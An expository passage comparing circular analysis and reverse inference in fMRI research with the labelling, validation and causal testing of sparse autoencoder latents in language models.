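Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid, single-step method. They argued that the inference rests on the significance test, and that the reported correlation only describes the data. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 12 people, a correlation must reach about 0.82 to pass p < 0.001, so any that pass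 will look very large, whereas with 100 people it need only reach 0.32. Lazar, in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), called the problem an old form of selection bias that also occurs outside fMRI.

In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues noted that nobody disputed that circular analysis inflates correlations. They rejected the defence that the correlations were only descriptive, because researchers had relied on their size. One paper claimed that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in a bodily skill, compared with 16% for a questionnaire, but only the brain figure came from a circular analysis. They accepted Yarkoni's point about sample size. In their survey, larger studies reported smaller correlations whether or not the analysis was circular. But 66 of the 78 correlations above their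 ceiling came from circular analyses.

They knew of only one reanalysis with independent data. In it, the correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56, so the share of variance explained dropped from 66% to 31%. An effect remained, but one case isn't enough to estimate how large the inflation usually is.

Five researchers from different sides of the dispute later found some common ground in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that a whole-brain search that corrects for the number of tests can show that an effect exists, but that circular estimates aren't useful measures of its size. Likewise, a properly corrected search of a dictionary of latents can show that some latent is related to a concept, but the strength of the relationship has to be measured on texts that weren't used in the search.

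### Searching a large dictionary

The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents whose values are independent noise, and a researcher correlates each one with a label on 300 sentences. A single correlation has a standard error of about 1/√300 ≈ 0.058. The largest of 16,384 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 4.0 standard errors above zero, so the best latent should have a correlation of about

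4.0 × 0.058 ≈ 0.23.

If only one latent had been tested, a correlation of 0.23 on 300 sentences would have a p-value below 0.0001. The same latent would have an expected correlation of zero on 300 new sentences. The table shows how the expected best correlation grows with the number of candidates.

| What the researcher searches | Candidates | Expected best correlation from noise |
|---|---|---|
| One latent chosen in advance | 1 | 0 |
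| The components of a typical high-order ICA | 75 | 0.14 |
| An SAE dictionary | 16,384 | 0.23 |
| The same dictionary, with 125 possible labels | About 2 million | 0.28 |

Real latents aren't independent or normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search gives better figures for a particular dictionary.

The simplest remedy is to split the sentences. If the researcher searches on 150 sentences, the best noise latent will reach a correlation of about 0.33. The researcher then tests only that latent on the other 150, where a correlation of 0.16 is enough for p < 0.05. The split loses some precision but removes the need to correct for 16,384 comparisons.

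### Naming brain components

Researchers commonly choose ICA components by their time courses, their resemblance to a published map, or the labels in a database of experiments. All four errors can occur with each method.

| Error | Choosing by task time course | Choosing by template | Choosing by database labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on the same data | Report the match with the task from the scan used to choose | Report the chosen map's likeness to the template as a result | Choose the model order that gives the neatest labels, then cite the neatness |
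| Searching many candidates | Take the best of 144 time courses | Take the best of 75 maps | Take the strongest of 125 labels |
| Naming by resemblance | "Colour-naming network" | "Salience network" | "Pain network" |
| Reverse inference | It is active, so the person is naming colours | It is active, so something salient has happened | It is active, so the person is in pain |

McKeown and colleagues had 144 time courses, each with 144 time points. If all of them were noise, the one that best matched the task would still have a correlation with it of about 0.24, positive or negative. Real time courses change slowly, which makes high chance correlations more likely. Because each volunteer repeated the task, a researcher could choose the component on one run and test it on the other. Even then, a component that follows the task might reflect eye movements, effort or head motion that changed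 along with the task.

Manoliu, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *Insular dysfunction within the salience network is associated with severity of symptoms*, extracted 75 components from resting scans of 25 people with depression and 25 healthy volunteers. As templates, they used seven published maps of three networks from an earlier analysis of 603 people, and for each map they chose the component that correlated with it most strongly. This procedure is automatic and prevents researchers from picking whichever component suits their hypothesis. But it selects a component even when the best match is poor, so readers need to know the highest correlation and the next highest.

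The choice of components probably did little to distort the main comparison, between patients and healthy volunteers, because the templates came from other people and did not depend on who was depressed. The names are a bigger problem. One of the seven components represents the "salience network", which other studies had linked to detecting important events. The patients had weaker connectivity in part of it, and Manoliu and colleagues suggest a link with abnormal processing of salience. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the scans don't test it, because the participants were lying still with their eyes closed. The connection with salience comes from the name and the earlier studies behind it.

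In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) uses "circular" in another sense, for analyses that present existing knowledge as new discovery, and estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. A researcher would be doing this if they found a known network by looking for the component most like it and then reported the network's existence as a result. Rubinov recommends building existing knowledge into a benchmark model and checking whether the proposed discovery adds anything to it.

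Databases provide a richer set of labels. Ray and colleagues multiplied a matrix of the labels for each BrainMap experiment by a matrix of how strongly each experiment expresses each component, which gave every component a weight for each of the 125 labels. This is more systematic than comparing a map with similar ones from memory, as researchers often do when they interpret resting scans. ICA also did not use the labels, so they had no influence on the components. But the same experiments produced both the components and the weights. A component derived largely from pain experiments will get a high weight for pain, and only new experiments can show whether it responds to pain in general.

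Ray and colleagues chose model orders of 20 and 70 components partly because the labels were neat. That neatness is therefore partly a result of the choice and can't count as separate evidence for those model orders.

### From an active component to a mental process

Russell Poldrack's 2006 critique made reverse inference a standard topic in brain imaging. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes the classic case, the anterior cingulate cortex. Early work found that this region responds to conflict between competing responses, and many papers then inferred conflict from activity there. Later work showed that mental or physical effort activates the region even without conflict.

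*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* sets out the logic with Bayes' theorem. If COG is the mental process and ACT is activity in the region, then

P(COG | ACT) = P(ACT | COG) × P(COG) / P(ACT).

An ordinary experiment has people perform a task and measures which brain regions become active. This estimates P(ACT | COG), the probability of activity given a cognitive process. Reverse inference requires P(COG | ACT), the probability of the process given activity, which also depends on how common the process is and how often the region is active without it. Suppose a region is active in 80% of experiments that involve conflict and 40% of those that don't. If half of all experiments involve conflict, observing activity raises the probability of conflict from 50% to 67%. If only 20% involve conflict, it raises the probability from 20% to 33%.

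Reverse inference can therefore provide evidence, and *When fixing problems kills personal development* argues that rejecting all of it is too pessimistic. Large databases allow researchers to estimate the missing probabilities. *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* uses Neurosynth, a tool for combining published results, to find terms that are probable given activity at a location. A term scores well only if articles that don't mention it rarely report activity there. But the results depend on how many experiments of each type the database contains, as *Multi-Modal Imaging of Neural Correlates of Motor Speed Performance* notes about BrainMap. Terms taken from articles may also reflect what researchers already believed about a region. If many researchers described anterior cingulate activity as conflict, the database will associate the two.

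The same issue arises whenever someone uses an SAE latent's label to interpret new text. Suppose a latent labelled "deception" fires on 90% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, only about 8% of the replies on which it fires will be deceptive. SAE researchers can measure how often the label is right more easily than neuroimaging researchers can, because they can run the model on as much text as they like. They still have to use text with a realistic share of deceptive replies, since a test set that is half deceptive would put the figure near 99%.

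### How SAE latents get their labels

Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have language models do it. Cunningham and colleagues labelled each latent using a method that Bills and colleagues had introduced in 2023 for single neurons.

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Record the latent's activation on every token and rescale it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
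2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Give five of them to GPT-4, along with the activations, and ask it to describe when the latent fires.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments. Five of these have high activations, and five are random fragments on which the latent's activation varies.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the auto-interpretability score.

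The score does detect bad descriptions. Among the first five latents in one SAE, "the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" sounds just as plausible but scored −0.11, so it didn't help predict where the latent fired. SAE latents scored higher on average than ICA components in the early layers, but the scores were about the same by the fourth layer.

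Newer versions often use a simpler task. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a description of the latent and then predicts which held-out sequences activate it at all. The score is the share of sequences the model gets right.

### What a held-out score leaves untested

Using new fragments for scoring removes one kind of circularity. If all five fragments shown to GPT-4 happened to mention football, it might write a description about football, but that description would predict the new fragments badly. A high score is therefore good evidence that the description isn't an accident of a few examples, but weaker evidence that it is right.

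All the fragments come from the same corpus. If most of its French text were recipes, the labels "French" and "recipes" would predict the latent's activations about equally well, and no number of additional fragments from that corpus would reliably distinguish them. Researchers in the fMRI debate made a similar point about sampling people. New runs with the same volunteers can confirm an effect in those volunteers, but a claim about the population requires new volunteers.

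The model that writes a description and the model that scores it are usually the same or come from the same company. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for scoring only because OpenAI's public interface didn't provide the necessary probabilities for GPT-4. Two related models may interpret a vague phrase in the same unusual way, which would give a misleading description a high score. They may also miss the same patterns. GPT-4 sometimes missed patterns that depended on the next or previous token, so a low score doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless.

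The examples also come from the top of the latent's range. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on court references, which make up 1% of the tokens it fires on. On the other 99%, which are unrelated to law, its activation is 1 or 3, equally often. A judge given the description "court references" predicts a high value for court references and zero for everything else. If half the scored tokens are court references, the correlation between prediction and activation is 0.98. In a representative sample of the tokens the latent fires on, the correlation is 0.62. In a small random sample with no court references, the judge predicts zero for every token, so the description explains none of the variation in activation.

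Cunningham and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by scoring descriptions on random fragments alone. Scores were much lower than with the mixture, as Bills and colleagues had found for neurons. SAE latents still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers, so the choice of fragments didn't explain their advantage. Random-only scores have the opposite bias. Cunningham and colleagues scored each latent on only 640 tokens, and a random sample that small would rarely contain strong activations, except for the most common latents. A larger sample spread over the whole range of activations would avoid both problems.

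Texts that fit the description but don't activate the latent are harder to find, because every scored fragment had to contain some activation. Gemma's "starts with S" latent, which doesn't activate on "short", could score well on such a test. To check for gaps, researchers need to start from the description, collect or write texts that fit it, and see whether the latent activates.

Finally, these descriptions cover what makes a latent fire but not how it affects the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found an apostrophe latent that promotes a following "s", another for contractions such as "I'll", and a third for contractions such as "don't". A reader who knew only that all three respond to apostrophes couldn't tell which next token each one affects. An output-based description would list the tokens that become more or less likely when the latent is active. Cunningham and colleagues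 worked this out by hand for a few latents but didn't give it to GPT-4, although they suspected that latents in later layers are often best explained by their effects.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this last problem in general terms as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. It distinguishes this mismatch from estimation error, which covers variation between samples and uncorrected searches. Held-out fragments reduce estimation error but can't correct a mismatch. The high scores of SAEs trained on random networks show the same mismatch, since a latent can be predictable without reflecting anything the network learned.

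### Whether interpretable latents are more useful

If a high auto-interpretability score meant that an SAE had found units the model uses, SAEs with higher scores should be better for controlling the model. Wang and colleagues tested this with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They computed each SAE's average score, then strengthened 100 of its latents, one at a time, while the model followed instructions. Another language model judged whether the output expressed the latent's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The researchers chose how much to strengthen the latents using five instructions and scored that choice on five others, which avoids the circularity of choosing and scoring on the same data.

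The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. When two of the SAEs differed, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token. Above 500 active latents, it was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. Interpretability scores are therefore a weak guide to choosing an SAE. Because the study compares averages for whole SAEs, we can't use it to judge how far to trust the label of a particular latent.

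Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much strengthening them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by about 53% compared with an earlier output-based method. They tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which would inflate the gain if they used the same instructions to choose the subset and to score it. After selection, the correlation with interpretability was about zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively. But in their outline of the method, they describe this correlation as being between interpretability and the gain from selection. Even if that gain is unrelated to interpretability, more interpretable SAEs could still steer slightly better.

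Labels have also been a poor basis for detecting concepts. Peng and colleagues review a 2025 study in which Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the original activations. In a second 2025 study, Wu and colleagues found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, were better than SAE latents at detecting 500 concepts.

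### SAEs as a source of hypotheses

Peng and colleagues offer the strongest defence of SAE labels, arguing that labels can be useful without being reliable. In the tests where SAEs did badly, the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or steer with it, so an unreliable latent directly worsened the results. SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concepts matter and needs a list of candidates to check.

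Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues for finding what makes people click on news headlines. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects latents that predict clicks, and asks a language model to describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. People or a language model then mark which headlines mention protests, and the researcher checks whether those headlines got more clicks. This check doesn't use the latent, so it would still be sound if the latent had missed half of the headlines about protests. Compared with several alternatives, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful.

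This answers most objections to labels. The hypothesis can be tested fairly even if a language model's description is vague, incomplete or drawn from the top of the range. But marking the headlines afresh doesn't remove the selection bias if the same headlines were used to choose the latent. If the best of the 16,384 noise latents has a correlation of 0.23 with clicks on 300 headlines, and the new marks correlate at 0.8 with that latent, their expected correlation with clicks is 0.8 × 0.23 ≈ 0.18. An ordinary test would give this a p-value of about 0.002, although the concept has nothing to do with clicks. The check therefore needs headlines that weren't used to choose the latent.

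The five fMRI researchers also strongly supported exploration. Asked in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* whether journals and researchers should discourage it in favour of confirmatory analysis, they jointly answered "No!" Poldrack pointed to resting-state networks, which researchers first found with exploratory methods and later confirmed with several others. Kriegeskorte warned that confirmatory analysis relies on more assumptions, so it is more likely to go wrong if they are false. The five objected to presenting an exploratory result as if it had passed a test. A single study can both explore and confirm if it sets aside some data for the confirmation.

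### What a sound label claim requires

GPT-4 described one latent as responding to the letter W and to words beginning with W. To support that label without circularity, a researcher should fix the choice of latent, the exact wording of the label and the activation level that counts as firing before testing it on new texts. If the researcher changes any of these after seeing the results, those results become exploratory, and the revised claim needs testing on another set of texts.

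The test texts should not be ones used to train the SAE, choose the latent or write its description. How much they need to differ from those texts depends on the claim. New web pages are enough to test a claim about web pages, but testing a claim about English in general also requires novels, transcripts and emails. Testing whether SAEs for this model typically contain such a latent requires SAEs trained from other random seeds.

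The researcher should sample tokens from the whole range of activations, including zero, and report both how often the label is right when the latent fires and how often the latent fires when the label applies. The first figure would reveal a latent that also responds weakly to unrelated words, and the second would reveal gaps like the one for "short".

The label should also fit the activations better than the most similar alternative labels do. "Tower" and "answer" contain a W but don't begin with one, so they separate the two halves of GPT-4's description. "One" begins with the sound of a W but not the letter. In this case, a few lines of code can mark the right answers. For a concept such as sarcasm, people or a model unrelated to the one that wrote the description should mark them without seeing the activations.

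If the researcher found the latent by searching for one that responds to words beginning with W, its score on the new texts needs no correction for the search, because it was the only candidate tested on them. This evidence supports a claim about when the latent fires, but showing that the model uses it to handle those words also requires an intervention.

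## Where the data and the access differ

Such interventions are much easier in a language model than in a brain. Interpretability researchers also have cleaner data than neuroscientists, and far more of it. But their task is harder in one respect, because an SAE usually has to find more latents than the activations have dimensions. These differences make some lessons from fMRI less relevant to SAEs and others more relevant.

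### Exact and nearly unlimited data

Even a perfect decomposition of an fMRI scan would describe blood flow, and researchers would still have to infer what the nerve cells were doing. SAEs decompose activations, which are the numbers the language model computes with, so methods for removing the effects of heartbeats and head movement from scans have little bearing on SAEs.

Small samples are also less of a problem. If 16,384 latents are pure noise, the best of them should correlate at about 0.23 with a label on 300 sentences, but at 4.0/√1,000,000 = 0.004 with a label on a million. Yarkoni blamed the inflated brain correlations mainly on small samples, and a researcher with a million labelled sentences can ignore that problem. But labels are scarcer than activations, and a researcher who has paid people to mark 300 sentences for sarcasm is not much better off than the neuroscientists were.

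Large samples make null models more important. With a million sentences, a correlation of 0.0033 gives p < 0.001 but explains only about 0.001% of the variation in the label. Many latents will correlate that weakly with many concepts, so showing that a correlation isn't zero establishes very little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats effects that exceed chance, but not the effects found in a randomised network, as a harder problem than the salmon's false positives.

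More data can't correct an objective that favours the wrong answer. Absorption and splitting lower an SAE's loss however much text it trains on.

A billion tokens from one model don't show whether other models work the same way, just as years of scans from one volunteer wouldn't show whether other people's brains do. But a researcher can choose texts of any kind, so it is easy to find out where a label stops fitting. Dorrell found a GPT-2 latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary web text but to nested indentation in code.

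### When a decomposition has only one answer

A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions allow only one answer, apart from changes of order and scale. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) gives the classic condition for ICA, which Comon proved in 1994. With as many independent sources as measurements, the answer is unique if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains that rotating Gaussian sources leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. A rotation mixes at least two sources, so a single Gaussian source causes no ambiguity. With two or more, ICA's search for a rotation fails, and although the software will still return a set of axes, some of them will be arbitrary.

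Even when sources outnumber measurements, the mixing directions are unique if the sources are independent, none is Gaussian, and no two directions lie along the same line. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) attributes this uniqueness to independence rather than sparsity. The result is of limited help with language models, where features such as "animal" and "dog" are clearly dependent. It also determines only the directions. When sources outnumber measurements, many combinations of source values can produce the same measurements, so a researcher could know every feature's direction and still not know which features are active on a token.

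Sparsity can settle both questions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider activations of the form a = Dz, where D has m columns and at most k entries of z are nonzero. They require that two different k-sparse vectors never give the same activation:

Dz = Dz′ only if z = z′.

This holds when any 2k columns of D are linearly independent. Given enough suitable samples, any other dictionary with m columns that reproduces the data using at most k of them at a time must be D, up to the order and scale of its columns. When k = 1, for example, each activation points along the direction of its single feature, so the directions in the data are the directions of the dictionary's columns.

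The theorem assumes exact sparsity and no noise, and it compares only dictionaries with the same m and k, so researchers can't use it to choose the number of latents. For example, Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes can be represented with six latents, two of them active at a time, or with nine latents, one active at a time.

The proofs also use enormous sample sizes. One version needs k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k active features. That comes to 3 × 15 = 45 samples for six features with two active, and about 10²²⁰ for 16,384 features with 80 active. Fewer samples may well be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any realistic SAE.

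When the condition fails, SAEs behave much as ICA does with Gaussian sources. SAEs with different seeds disagreed on the 20 artificial features that Gerasimov and colleagues confined to a plane. The condition fails for these features because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the features by collecting examples in which only one unstable latent was active and clustering what the other latents left unexplained. This works for the same reason that recovery works when k = 1.

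*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. One of its examples represents three features in two dimensions. The first feature has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If the features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two nearly cancel, leaving an activation of (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's latents are then 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first and the third doesn't appear at all.

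The error isn't really the SAE's fault, because true strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activation. Its decoder vectors are correct in this example, so the error is in how active each feature is. Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery is possible, and the solution is unique, in the limit where features are so rare that hardly any two are active together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggested that Gemma has about 200 active features per token, which is very far from that limit.

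Even when only one answer exists, training may not find it. The uniqueness condition essentially held in Korznikov and colleagues' test, which had about 20 features active at a time, because any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certainly independent. Yet most of the SAE designs they tested recovered less than a tenth of the features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) offers a guarantee that also covers training, but only for one algorithm and a specific statistical model of the activations.

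The condition Dorrell used to rule out nested latents is a more practical test for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. Features pass if, whenever one of them is off, the others still reach the extremes of their range. Independent features pass, and many correlated ones can too, but "animal" and "dog" fail because "dog" is never on when "animal" is off. As with ICA, whether the method can recover the right components depends on how the unknown sources occur together, which we can't fully determine from the recovered components. The fMRI dispute over independence is therefore at least as relevant to SAEs as to ICA, since SAEs need further assumptions to handle their extra latents.

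### What the weights show

An fMRI scan does not measure how strongly neurons are connected. The corresponding numbers in a language model are its weights, which anyone who has the model can read. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses the weights to predict what a latent does without running the model on any text.

Liu and Deng multiply a latent's decoder vector by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into a score for every possible next token. The latent should promote the tokens with the highest scores. For one latent in Gemma-2-9B, these include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Multiplying the encoder vector by the model's token embeddings likewise shows which input tokens should activate the latent. Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores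 are concentrated on a few tokens.

On average, 24% of latents per layer in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed when judged by the tokens they promote. These figures don't estimate how many latents are meaningful, because Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for one layer. The pattern across layers is more informative. In Gemma, the share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from almost nothing to more than 50% in the last layer, while the share that responded to coherent input tokens started high and fell. Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, and Llama uses separate ones, which probably explains the difference. The pattern in Gemma therefore doesn't hold for language models in general.

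Liu and Deng then tested the predictions by removing latents. For each semantic latent, they took the text that activated it most strongly, set the latent to zero and measured the change in the score of the token it was predicted to promote most. They compared this change with the effect of removing a non-semantic latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic latents.

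Some latents affect which earlier tokens the model attends to rather than what it predicts. An attention layer compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and researchers can use the weights to predict how a latent should change a token's query or key. When Liu and Deng removed latents they had selected this way for their effect on queries, the effect on attention was typically 43 to 2,161 times as large as for matched latents. For latents selected for their effect on keys, it was 9 to 37 times as large. A description based only on the text that activates these latents would miss these effects.

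This evidence avoids much of the circularity in labelling, because the prediction comes from the weights and the test comes from running the model. But Liu and Deng tested each latent only on its strongest example, and its weaker activations might have different effects. The method also works for any direction, whether or not the model uses it as a unit. For example, a latent that merges "animal" and "dog" would probably also promote a coherent list of tokens.

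### Removing components from brains and networks

Neuroscientists can also get causal evidence that fMRI alone can't provide. They study people whose brains were damaged by strokes or injuries, and they briefly stimulate or disrupt a region with magnetic pulses or electrodes. But nobody chooses where a stroke occurs, and stimulation affects many cells at once, which may belong to several ICA components. An SAE researcher can remove one latent on one token, leave everything else unchanged and run the same text again.

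Such precise interventions raise the hope that a latent's effects might be reproducible even when the latent itself isn't. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report such a result for small neural networks that solve physics equations, such as the equation for the spread of heat. Each network takes a position and a time as input and predicts a quantity such as temperature. The researchers trained three networks on each of six problems and three SAEs on each network, each with 512 latents for 128 dimensions.

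For each physical property, such as the steepness of the temperature curve, they found the latent that correlated with it most strongly. They calculated the property from a separate solution to the equation because using the network's own output would have been circular. They subtracted the latent's contribution from the network's activations and measured how the output changed. The latent's footprint is the smallest share of positions and times that contains 80% of that change. The table gives average footprints. The sparse linear dictionary resembles an SAE but allows negative activations.

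| Problem | SAE | Sparse linear dictionary | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 16.5% | 27.8% | 70.0% | 58.7% |
| Burgers (shock waves) | 37.4% | 34.1% | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| Allen–Cahn (moving boundaries) | 47.6% | 41.2% | 57.6% | 62.2% |
| Convection, slow | 36.6% | 42.3% | 54.6% | 57.1% |
| Convection, fast | 37.3% | 29.2% | 74.5% | 65.3% |
| Schrödinger (quantum waves) | 17.9% | 31.2% | 40.6% | 53.8% |

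Patil and colleagues state that the SAE had the smallest footprint on all six problems, but the sparse linear dictionary did better on three. When they matched latents between SAEs trained on the same network, cosine similarity averaged only 0.33 to 0.37, and fewer than 2% of pairs exceeded 0.7. Yet they report that footprints barely varied between networks for four of the six problems. They conclude that localised effects are a property of the network rather than of any particular SAE.

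The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The latents varied between SAEs trained on the same network, whereas the footprints were stable between different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining the SAE. A footprint also measures how much of the domain an effect covers, not where, so two latents that act in entirely different places can have equal footprints.

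The networks' final step is linear as well. The effect of removing latent k at position x and time t is therefore

Δu(x,t) = z_k(x,t) × (W_out d_k),

where d_k is the latent's decoder vector and W_out contains the network's output weights. For a network with one output, the second factor is a single number that doesn't depend on x or t. A map of the effect is then just a rescaled map of where the latent is active, so any latent that is rarely active will tend to have a small footprint. The intervention confirms that the latent's direction affects the output, but it adds no new evidence about where.

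Patil and colleagues also compared each chosen latent with ten others of similar average activity. They define the difference so that a negative value means the chosen latent had the smaller footprint. The difference was negative for two problems and positive for four, but they describe some of the positive values as favourable. It is still plausible that effects can be more reproducible than latents. A better test would train several SAEs on one network, remove the best latent for the same property from each, and check whether the output changes in the same places.

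Interpretability researchers can also replace the whole network with one that has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs from many seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of the latents could still score well, but few latents recurred across seeds, whereas a large group did in SAEs trained on the trained GPT-2. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, a difference that interpretability scores could miss. Neuroscientists have no such control, because they can't scan a living brain that is identical except for having learned nothing.

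### Backup pathways and misleading interventions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers with full access to a network still face the problem of choosing between explanations, for two reasons. The first is underspecification, which means that several explanations fit the same observations equally well. It mainly affects methods that only observe activations, including SAEs. Methods that intervene are mainly affected by the second, overdetermination, which means that the network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour.

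The paper demonstrates overdetermination with a network that has one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A common way to test an explanation is to switch off every unit it leaves out and check whether the output stays the same. The table also includes a second test, in which the experimenter sets one unit to 1 while the input is 0, and the real network outputs 1.

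| Units in the explanation | Output survives switching off the rest | Correct when A is set to 1 | Correct when B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Three explanations pass the usual test. Preferring the simplest doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable and no general rule could favour one over the other. Setting individual units to 1 rules out every explanation except the correct one.

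An experimenter who removed only A would see no change and might conclude that the network doesn't use A. Language models can behave this way. The paper cites McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that other components compensated after they removed one, and called this the hydra effect. SAEs can create a similar problem by themselves. Because of absorption, removing the "starts with S" latent does nothing on the word "short", where another latent carries that information. A latent whose removal has no effect may therefore still represent something the model uses. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when a patient recovers an ability after losing the region that seemed to support it.

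Interventions can also produce an effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In activation patching, an experimenter copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda showing that patching only part of an activation can mislead in this way.

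Suppose direction u distinguishes French from English text, but no later layer reads it. A perpendicular direction w strongly affects the output, but it is always zero on ordinary text. Let u be 0 for English and 1 for French, and take the direction halfway between them, v = (u + w)/√2. Copying the French value along v into an English run adds

(1/√2)v = u/2 + w/2.

The model never uses u, and w varies with language only when someone intervenes. But the patch raises w from 0 to 0.5, which changes the output, and v also distinguishes French from English, so an experimenter would mistake v for the direction the model uses for language.

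Steering, which adds a latent's decoder vector to the activations, carries a similar risk. If the model reads a property along one direction, steering along another direction at 60° to it has roughly half the effect, so many directions will work to some degree. Suppose the model represents "animal" as a and "dog" as b. Adding the merged latent (a + b)/√2 increases both by 0.71. The model may well start writing about dogs, which would seem to confirm the label "dog" even though the model's direction for dogs is b. Successful steering shows that a direction affects the output. To argue that the direction is the model's unit, a researcher would also have to show that nearby directions, and the parts it can be split into, explain the model's behaviour less well.

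### Whether there is a right answer to find

Realists about interpretability hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, which researchers should try to discover. They can reply that ambiguous evidence doesn't make the network ambiguous. The example with A and B supports this reply, because the network has a definite structure that a better experiment reveals. The two punctuation models also support it, because an intervention could tell them apart even though their activations are identical.

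*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, without rejecting realism, that anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, which is the same requirement as identifiability. Testing the network in more ways can rule out explanations, but it is hard to know which tests to run. In the example, the experimenter already knew that A and B were the units to set. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the explanations.

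The paper takes the pragmatic position that explanations are simplified models, which researchers judge by how well they predict and control the network. On this view, the right dictionary depends on the purpose, so a small one might be best for monitoring and a large one for finding rare concepts. But researchers still have to state the purpose and compare the result with a null model. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them rather than only the one the method returned.

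Realists and pragmatists disagree most sharply about cases that better experiments couldn't settle. Suppose 20 latents from one SAE and 20 from another span the same plane, and later layers use a token's position in that plane without favouring any axis. No intervention could show which set of latents is the model's own, because neither is. A realist could still say that the model uses the plane, but there would be no further fact about which latents it uses. If later layers read only certain directions in the plane, those directions would be good candidates for the model's units, and a researcher with access to the weights could look for them.
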